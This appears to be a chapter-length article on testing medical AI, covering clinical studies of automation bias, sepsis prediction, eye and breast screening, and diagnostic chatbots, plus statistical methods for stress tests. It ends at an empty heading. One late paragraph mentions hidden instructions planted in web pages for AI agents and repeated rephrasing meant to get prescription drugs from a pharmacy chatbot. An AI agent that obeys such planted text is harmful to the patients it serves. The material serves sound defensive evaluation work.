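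*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, affects clinicians too, even though their training should make them better at spotting a bad suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

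| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is measured against mammograms on which the suggestion was right, so some of it may come from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. The gap between the experience groups is more informative, because they did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, but the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when it was wrong.

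*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians saw either unaltered advice from GPT-4o or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but this was evidently not enough to protect them from the errors.

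Medical experience may help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised study of radiology residents reading written breast-imaging cases, found that the level of training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09).

The same problem occurs in ordinary practice and is older than language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

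Clinicians can also fail to use good advice, and testing the model alone can't reveal either problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that in an earlier randomised study, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. On stored photographs, its sensitivity and specificity were above 90%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) describes its use at 11 Thai clinics. Beede and colleagues, who worked at Google, observed and interviewed nurses between November 2018 and August 2019.

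Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and the results could take ten weeks. The system could return a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

The retinal screening system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. A good photograph of the retina needs a dark room, so that the pupil opens wide, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The system was designed to reject poor images rather than guess, which is sensible, but the study's rules required nurses to refer those patients to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some patients would have had to travel a long way and miss work because of a blurred photograph, even though nurses sometimes thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study.

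Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because each image had to be uploaded, which took 60 to 90 seconds. At one clinic, a two-hour internet outage cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

These problems came from the rooms, the network and the referral rule, so a test on stored photographs would not have revealed them. Google later changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

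Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later published a larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, which analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both. These results suggest that the problems seen in the earlier fieldwork had more to do with how the system was first deployed than with the classifier itself.

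### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record software. The model repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and could alert staff when the risk crossed a threshold. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and about 12% of those involved sepsis.

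Between December 2018 and October 2019, the model would have flagged about 22 new patients a day, of whom fewer than three had sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of those with sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other, but it could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

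*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) suggests one reason why the published figures looked better. The study examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the study also excluded predictions made after clinicians had started to test for sepsis or treat it. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability therefore came from the clinicians' own suspicions, as with the lactate tests on the invented ward.

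In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic changed its definition of sepsis onset, stopped relying on antibiotic orders as a predictor and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Both Michigan studies used records from before these changes, so their figures don't apply to the newer version.

### How a silent trial works

A hospital can find out most of this before any nurse sees an alert. A silent trial of a sepsis model would go roughly like this:

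1. The hospital fixes the version of the model and the threshold, and writes down how well the model must do to go further.
2. Engineers connect the model to the live records. It scores each patient using only the data available at that moment, and the scores stay hidden from staff.
3. The software logs every score with its time and inputs, so that nobody can later replace a missing test result with one that arrived the next day.
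4. After a few months, clinicians who haven't seen the scores decide which patients had sepsis and when it began.
5. Researchers compare the two records. They calculate sensitivity and predictive value, count the alerts per ward per day, and measure how long before or after the first treatment each alert would have come.

Timing in the last step matters as much as accuracy. An alert that would have gone off at 2 p.m. for a patient who started antibiotics at 11 a.m. counts as correct but couldn't have helped.

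The silent period is also the best chance to measure accuracy, because the alerts can't yet affect care. Once alerts are live, a nurse may respond to one early enough to prevent sepsis. That alert is then recorded as a false alarm, which can lower the model's measured accuracy.

Because nobody acts on the output, a silent trial can't show whether staff would come to ignore the alerts or trust them too much, or whether earlier treatment would have helped patients. The Thai system could have passed a silent trial in a clinic with good photographs, since the unnecessary trips began only when nurses had to act on its rejections.

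### A clinician's assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

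*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to fit the tool into a visit. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic and tried running them when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes.

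Early tests also produced too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the standard. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is of little use after the decision has been made.

Two studies have tested the tool. In the first, a quality-improvement study, staff from Penda and OpenAI gave it to about half of the clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) describes the second, a randomised trial. Researchers at a Kenyan research institute, the University of Birmingham and the health non-profit PATH led the trial, and Penda staff co-authored the paper. The researchers randomly assigned clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without the tool.

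| | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,347 patients analysed, 103 clinical officers |
| Quality of care, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Patients' outcomes, with and without AI | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure within 14 days |

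The first study found large absolute reductions in errors, with one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The treatment figure implies that physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. But both studies judged quality from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care.

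Neither study found a significant difference in patients' outcomes. In the trial, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The split between groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more, so a small benefit is plausible but not established.

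The low failure rate made any benefit hard to detect. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits the tool with catching an infant's heart defect she would have missed. The trial could include many such cases without showing a difference in the average, but one clinician's account isn't enough to tell how common they are.

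#### What happened to the red warnings

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. In 71.6% of cases, the panel considered the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

The model's advice was usually sound, but clinicians often used only part of it. A silent trial could have measured how sound the advice was, but not how much of it clinicians used. The panel rated 4.2% of warnings as at least somewhat unsafe, which is a reason not to require clinicians to follow the model's advice.

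Support for staff may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Korom and colleagues report that the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The trial added no incentives or enforcement. The size of the effect may also be consistent across the two studies, and fewer errors in the notes may not change much for patients who mostly have minor illnesses and recover anyway.

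### Mammography in Sweden

The strongest evidence of success in a clinic comes from MASAI, a trial that Lund University ran within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas.

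*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to the two screening methods. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This rate matters because a program could find more cancers at screening and still miss fast-growing ones.

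HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, and it did. The "12% fewer" in AusDoc's headline is much less certain. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

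Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI required 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers than standard reading. Epocrates reports that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% of standard reading, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The extra detections therefore did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

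It is less clear how much those detections help patients. Based on the published figures, standard screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women and AI-supported screening found about 6.4, or 1.4 more, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

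### Conversational systems with real patients

#### AMIE in Boston

AMIE is a Google chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses. It had done well in earlier tests with actors playing patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, ran the study together.

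Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment while a doctor watched by video call, ready to step in. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary. The study had no comparison group without AMIE.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they made corrections or clarifications in three cases, one of them to rule out a possible emergency. A hundred conversations without a stop are reassuring but too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100.

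The researchers reviewed patients' charts eight weeks later to find the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of 98 cases and listed it in 90%. Physicians who didn't know which plan came from whom rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the clinicians had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, without a test to confirm it. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE's measured accuracy would be too high. Seeing the list may also have improved the clinicians' own lists, and unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient.

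Of the 114 patients who started, seven dropped out because of technical trouble or departures from the study's rules, and five because the system failed. Halfway through, AMIE's replies became so slow that the researchers switched it to a faster model. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary.

The study also excluded many of the patients that stress tests are meant to represent. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, English as their main language and a single complaint, and they could not have a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint.

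#### PreA in China

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a proper control group. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and sent the specialist a report. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or receive usual care.

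According to a commentary by Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the average consultation fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes with the PreA chatbot alone. Results were about the same when staff helped, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot by themselves. Specialists' average rating of care coordination rose from 1.73 to 3.69 on a five-point scale.

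Basu points out that the control group's specialists received only the patient's age and sex, so almost any report would have seemed an improvement. The reduction in consultation time is the more reliable result because it comes from hospital records, but it doesn't account for the time patients spent with the chatbot. A three-minute consultation also isn't necessarily better than a four-minute one. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients came to harm.

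#### Patients' and clinicians' ratings

A third study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested a Google chatbot with 802 participants in the United States. The chatbot helps people prepare for an appointment. Clinicians' ratings and participants' ratings were not significantly correlated, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction alone. Patients can judge whether they feel prepared, but they may not know if the chatbot left out an important question.

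### Conditions that went with success

The studies differ in what they measured, but they can be compared on how narrow the task was and whether somebody else could catch a mistake before it affected the patient:

| Setting | Narrow task | Someone could catch a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for the UK public | No | No | No better than people's usual methods |
| Thai eye screening, 2018–19 | Yes | Only after a referral | One image in five rejected |
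| AI Consult, Nairobi | No | Yes, the clinical officer | Better notes, no clear change in outcomes |
| Mammography, Sweden | Yes | Yes, a radiologist read every scan | Less work, no more interval cancers |
| AMIE, Boston | No | Yes, a supervisor and the patient's clinician | No conversation stopped |
| PreA, China | Partly | Yes, the specialist | Shorter consultations, safety not measured |

The systems in Sweden and Thailand each had one narrow task, which helped in Sweden but wasn't enough in Thailand. The Swedish programme gave Transpara images from an established screening service, and a radiologist read every one. In Thailand, the nurse had no authority to overrule the system when it rejected a photograph, though that rule could be changed without a better classifier.

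The effect of staff support is harder to assess because it can hide a system's weaknesses. AMIE's safety record comes from conversations that a doctor watched from start to finish, and few clinics could sustain that supervision. PreA's arm without staff help better tests whether patients can manage alone, though only for the outcomes it measured.

The evidence on training is mixed. Penda's results improved as it worked with its clinicians, but Qazi's physicians followed bad advice despite 20 hours of instruction. Penda's training was meant to make clinicians pay more attention to the tool, while Qazi's physicians needed to be more suspicious of it. A hospital has to teach both, and none of these studies measured whether the same staff could learn both.

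## How to design a stress test

A useful stress test starts from the place where people will use the system, but developers often start from the data they already have. In the Thai eye clinics, a visitor could see that most screening rooms were too bright, which nobody could have learned from stored photographs. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 large general-purpose models trained on medical or biological data in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. About 31% of the models had no robustness test. For a third of them, the evidence of robustness included similar performance on several data sets, which proves little because the relationship between those data sets is usually unknown.

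Xian and colleagues suggest that developers first write a *robustness specification*, a list of the situations in which a model must keep working at one particular task. Adding what went wrong in earlier stress tests gives a procedure with nine steps:

1. State what the system is for and who will use it.
2. List the faults it will meet, using incident reports and local records.
3. Measure how often each fault occurs.
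4. Decide the right behaviour for each fault: answer, ask, abstain or refer.
5. Have clinicians check every altered case.
6. Set the pass marks before running anything.
7. Test clinicians under the same conditions.
8. Keep some of the cases secret.
9. Repeat the test after every update to the model.

### Finding the faults and counting them

One of Xian's example specifications is for a chatbot that helps people order over-the-counter medicines. It covers conversations of up to 12 turns, typing errors, drug interactions, dosage limits and questions about drugs that don't exist. The chatbot may decline to help if a customer won't give enough information, and it must decline requests for prescription drugs. The specification includes no frequencies or pass marks, so a pharmacy would have to add both. The pharmacy would also have to specify who the user is, because a customer might take a dose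 with a tenfold error that a pharmacist would notice.

Incident reports can supply part of the list of faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device problems in a public database, MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events involving AI devices, including 30 injuries and one death, but these came from only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those studied. The lack of reports about the rest is weak evidence of safety. A radiologist who misses a tumour because software cleared the scan may never find out, whereas a nurse can see that a pump has stopped. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well MAUDE captures problems specific to AI.

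Testers can use MAUDE as a checklist of possible device problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the MAUDE reports it examined into 27 standard categories, and a tester can check which of these could affect the system. The database can't show how often problems occur because it depends on people choosing to report them, as *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device* notes about a device for sealing punctured arteries.

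The frequency of each problem has to come from local records. Suppose a pharmacy chain randomly samples 400 customer messages, and two pharmacists note what is wrong with each. If 100 leave out a fact the chatbot needs, the frequency of that problem is 25%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

The list may be too long to test in full. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* ranks faults by multiplying scores for how often a fault occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. In its example, a model that isn't robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, while an improper input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. The totals are good enough for deciding what to test first, but they don't measure risk, because the scores are judgements and a common, minor fault can get the same total as a rare, severe one.

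### Checking the altered cases

Someone has to write down the right behaviour for each case before seeing the system's answers. Afrasyab's test shows why, since 14 of its 33 shortened messages turned out to be answerable as they stood. A clinician reviewing an altered case should decide whether it could occur in practice and whether the alteration changes the right response.

Many published tests would fail the first check. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used situations a clinician could plausibly meet. Eight of the 19 studies that involved experts met this standard (42%), compared with three of the other 14 (21%). Involving experts didn't guarantee plausibility, and the numbers are too small to show that it helped.

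Chang and colleagues rated 19 studies implausible, 15 of them for trying to deceive the model, for example by telling it to explain why a wrong answer was right, and three for using an unrealistic format. A real record might describe a blood test as "not documented", but it wouldn't replace the name of the test with a computer's placeholder.

Their remaining category, changing a basic attribute such as the patient's sex, is harder to accept as a fault. The next patient with the same symptoms may well be a woman, and swapping the attribute is one of the few ways to find out whether a model would treat her differently. The reviewer should judge whether the new case is plausible, not whether one patient could be both versions.

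Some alterations are supposed to change the output. If a patient's lactate rises and everything else stays the same, a sepsis model's risk estimate shouldn't fall. *Metamorphic testing* checks rules of this kind, which lets a tester find errors without knowing the right answer for any patient. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) sets out five checks for each rule before it enters a test, including a source in a clinical guideline, a review by two or three intensive care physicians, and confirmation in real patient data. The pilot study postponed the physicians' review and the data check, so its rules are based mostly on guidelines.

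### Giving clinicians the same test

If the chatbot mishandles 30% of badly written messages, the pharmacy needs to know how many of the same messages its own pharmacists would mishandle, since some may be too unclear for anyone to handle correctly.

The pharmacists should see the same messages, be equally free to ask questions and use a format they know. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared AI with doctors. In one, a Google system put the correct diagnosis first in 78% of its consultations with actors, compared with 66% for primary care physicians. But everyone had to consult by live text chat, which the physicians weren't used to, and that may explain some of the 12-point gap.

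### Accuracy in the field

Once the pharmacy has frequencies and results, it can estimate how often the chatbot will behave correctly in use. Here are invented results for three kinds of message:

| Customer's message | Share of messages | Right behaviour | Chatbot behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and clear | 60% | Answer | 92% |
| Leaves out a necessary fact | 25% | Ask | 80% |
| Requests a prescription drug or describes a dangerous symptom | 15% | Decline or refer | 70% |

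If condition *i* makes up a share *f* of cases and the system has accuracy *a* in it, then:

$$\text{expected field accuracy} = \sum_i f_i a_i = 0.60 \times 0.92 + 0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.70 = 85.7\%$$

The pharmacy should report the worst condition, 70%, beside this average, because mistakes in that row are the most dangerous. The average also depends on the weights. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (Gu et al., 2025) gives the five tests in its robustness score equal weight. Equal weights here would give 80.7%, the average for a pharmacy that gets the three kinds of message equally often.

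Another branch can reuse the results if its customers make the same kinds of mistake, even if the rates differ. If the three conditions account for 40%, 30% and 30% of its messages, expected accuracy falls to 81.8%. The conditions must not overlap. A message that leaves out a fact and also describes a dangerous symptom needs its own row, or the pharmacy will count it twice.

With 200 test messages of each kind, the margin of error is about 2.8 points for the average but 6.4 points for the worst condition. A pharmacy that cares most about dangerous symptoms should therefore include more of those messages than their 15% share, then use the weights to correct the average.

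### Scoring abstention

Accuracy on answered cases means little without the share of cases answered, because a system could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and a hospital adds a monitor that withholds answers it classifies as unsafe. The monitor blocks 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones.

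$$\text{share answered} = \frac{840}{1{,}000} = 84\% \qquad \text{accuracy among answered} = \frac{810}{840} = 96.4\%$$

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) describes three measures that Guerin and colleagues proposed for such monitors: the share of unsafe outputs the monitor catches (70% here), the share it lets through (30%) and the share of safe outputs it blocks (10%). The first two always add up to 100%, so one of them is redundant. The third is necessary because a monitor could catch every unsafe output by blocking everything.

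To decide whether the monitor is worth having, the hospital must say how bad a wrong answer is. Give a right answer one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus *c* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if:

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses four, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. On an ordinary exam the penalty for a wrong answer, *c*, is zero, so guessing never lowers the score. GPT-5 was under this rule when it named diseases from missing pictures. In the example above, the model scores 900 − 100*c* without the monitor and 810 − 30*c* with it, so the monitor raises the score once *c* exceeds about 1.3.

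This scheme gives no penalty for abstaining, but somebody has to handle the 160 withheld cases. The hospital can subtract a penalty from the score for each of them. It should also count an abstention as correct when the agreed behaviour for that case was to ask or refer.

### Weighting errors by harm

A wrong answer can cost a patient an afternoon or a life. Take two invented triage systems, each tested on 1,000 cases. System A misses 4 emergencies and sends 16 people to hospital needlessly. System B misses 1 and sends 49 needlessly. A makes 20 errors and B makes 50, but if a missed emergency is 50 times as harmful as a needless visit, their harm scores are:

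$$A: 4 \times 50 + 16 = 216 \qquad B: 1 \times 50 + 49 = 99$$

Readers may dispute the choice of 50, so the tester should also publish the weight at which the ranking reverses, which here is 11. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than 11 times as bad as a needless trip should prefer B.

For real systems, clinicians must supply the severity ratings. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the NOHARM test uses 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and 12,747 expert ratings of possible actions. It counts harmful omissions as well as harmful advice. Across 31 language models, recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety was only moderately correlated with scores on existing knowledge tests, so a hospital can't use those scores in place of a safety test. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends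 reporting how often harmful behaviour occurs, how severe it is and under what conditions, instead of a single total. A weighted score is still useful for choosing between two systems if the counts behind it are also reported.

### Comparing clean and altered cases

Suppose the pharmacy sends the chatbot 500 clean messages and then the same 500 with typing errors:

| | Right with errors | Wrong with errors | Total |
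|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean message | 410 | 40 | 450 |
| Wrong on clean message | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

Call the 40 cases that went from right to wrong *b* and the 10 that went from wrong to right *c*. Accuracy drops from 90% to 84%, a net loss of 6 points, and the 95% interval is:

$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2/n}}{n} = 6.0 \pm 2.7 \text{ points}$$

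The true loss is probably between 3.3 and 8.7 points. The pharmacy used the same messages in both halves of the test, and this pairing removed differences in difficulty between sets of messages. With different messages in each half, the margin of error would have been about 4.2 points instead of 2.7.

The flip rate is at least 10%, since the answers to 50 of the 500 messages changed between right and wrong. It could be higher, because some of the 40 messages answered wrongly both times may have received two different wrong answers.

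McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between *b* and *c* could be chance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{30^2}{50} = 18$$

If typing errors made no difference overall, a value this large would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. The formula becomes unreliable when few answers change, and *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 20 do. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the ordinary exact test too cautious and recommended a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For GPT-5's nine losses and five gains on AI-MASLD's contradictory messages, this lowers the probability from 42% to 30%, so luck is still a good explanation.

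Whether the chatbot passes depends on the largest loss the pharmacy will accept. The pharmacy should set this limit before the test, because testers who choose it afterwards can make almost any chatbot pass. With this result, the chatbot passes if the limit is 10 points, because the whole interval lies below 10, but fails if the limit is 5. A result of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7 should also fail at a limit of 5, because the test hasn't ruled out a larger loss.

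#### Changes that happen without a perturbation

Language models often answer with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing test results, reports that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. A stress test therefore needs a null run, in which the tester sends the same clean cases twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test and sets its limits in advance. If 6% of the pharmacy's answers change between two identical runs, typing errors can't account for all of a 10% flip rate.

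The null run matters even more when researchers keep only the questions that a model first got right, as in *MedFuzz*. If a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, it will get about 10% of the kept questions wrong on the second try, even with the wording unchanged.

### Why variants are not new patients

Sixteen versions of one asthma case tell a tester a lot about that case and little about the next patient. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. For *n* responses, with *m* variants of each vignette and a correlation *r* between responses to the same vignette, it is:

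$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1) \times r}$$

The triage test of ChatGPT Health had 64 emergency responses, from four vignettes with 16 variants each. If responses to the same vignette have a correlation of 0.8, an assumed but plausible value, the effective sample size is 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.8), or about five. For a rate near 50%, 64 independent responses would give a margin of error of about 12 points. With this correlation, the margin is 3.6 times as wide (√13), about 44 points, which leaves almost any rate possible. This example isn't extreme, since *evalci* cites a finding by Miller that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

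The standard remedy, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses, is to resample whole questions together with all their variants when calculating the interval. This gives a reliable margin of error if there are plenty of questions, but not if there are only four. Adding variants doesn't help much either. At the same correlation, matching 200 independent cases would take 163 vignettes with 16 variants each. The tester would write 37 fewer vignettes but need 2,608 responses.

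Variants of the same vignette are still the right tool for measuring what a perturbation does. Adding a reassuring friend to a vignette, for example, isolates the friend's effect on that case, but the tester needs many vignettes to learn whether the effect is general.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the chatbot handles 300 independent messages about dangerous symptoms without a mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 1%. For any reasonably large number of cases, the limit is close to:

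$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the "rule of three", a pharmacy that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 independent cases with no failures.

The rule of three requires the effective sample size. If 320 flawless responces came from 20 vignettes with 16 variants each, dividing 3 by 320 gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the failure rate. But if responses to variants of the same vignette have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 25 and the limit is about 12%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of case in the test, so flawless responses to 3,000 stroke cases would not show how well the system handles asthma.

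### Choices without a single right answer

#### Realistic faults and worst cases

A test of realistic faults estimates how often patients will get bad answers, while a worst-case test searches for the inputs that do the most damage. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), software attacked each model for up to five rounds, and a median of 94% of initially correct exam answers became wrong. This figure doesn't fit into the formula for field accuracy because no one knows how often patients would write such messages.

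Xian and colleagues recommend starting a stress test from faults that people expect in use, because limiting an attack to small changes doesn't make it realistic. Researchers often cap the number of characters they may alter, but adding a single zero turns 5 mg into 50 mg and changes the right answer. A long message from a customer may contain dozens of misspelled characters and still keep its meaning.

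Some users do have a reason to attack, however. A customer who wants a prescription drug may rephrase the request ten times, so repeated attempts are a realistic test of the pharmacy's chatbot. *Agentic AI in medicine* points out that AI agents that read web pages can also encounter hidden instructions that someone else has planted. Chang and colleagues classed prompts of this kind as clinically implausible, which is fair for a conversation with a well-meaning doctor but understates the risk for an agent with internet access.

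#### Single faults and combinations

Testing one fault at a time shows a developer what to fix, but it can make a system look safer than it is. Real faults occur together, and the doctors in VeriSim lost more accuracy with each added type of noise. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten faults make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even at a single level of severity.

The local sample shows which combinations of conditions to test. If 20% of a clinic's photographs are blurred and 10% are dark, 2% would be both by chance alone. A clinic with one badly lit room and a slow camera might find that 8% are both, and dark, blurred photographs should then have their own row in the table of conditions.

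#### Public and secret cases

When a test's cases are public, other people can find mistakes. Fraile Navarro's group could repeat the triage test because Ramaswamy's group had released its vignettes. But Pan and colleagues warn that developers start to target well-known tests.

A tester can publish the method, the scoring rules and a sample of the cases, and keep the other cases secret. If a new model improves much more on the public cases than on the secret ones, it has probably learned the public cases. The secret cases become less secret with use, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the cases there. The tester should check how long the company keeps them and replace some of them regularly.

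Secret cases are most valuable after an update. The tester can run the old and new versions on the same secret cases and compare the results case by case. An update that fixes 25 cases and breaks another 25 leaves accuracy unchanged, but staff who have learned where the old version fails will not expect the new errors.

### Testing agents on how they reach an answer

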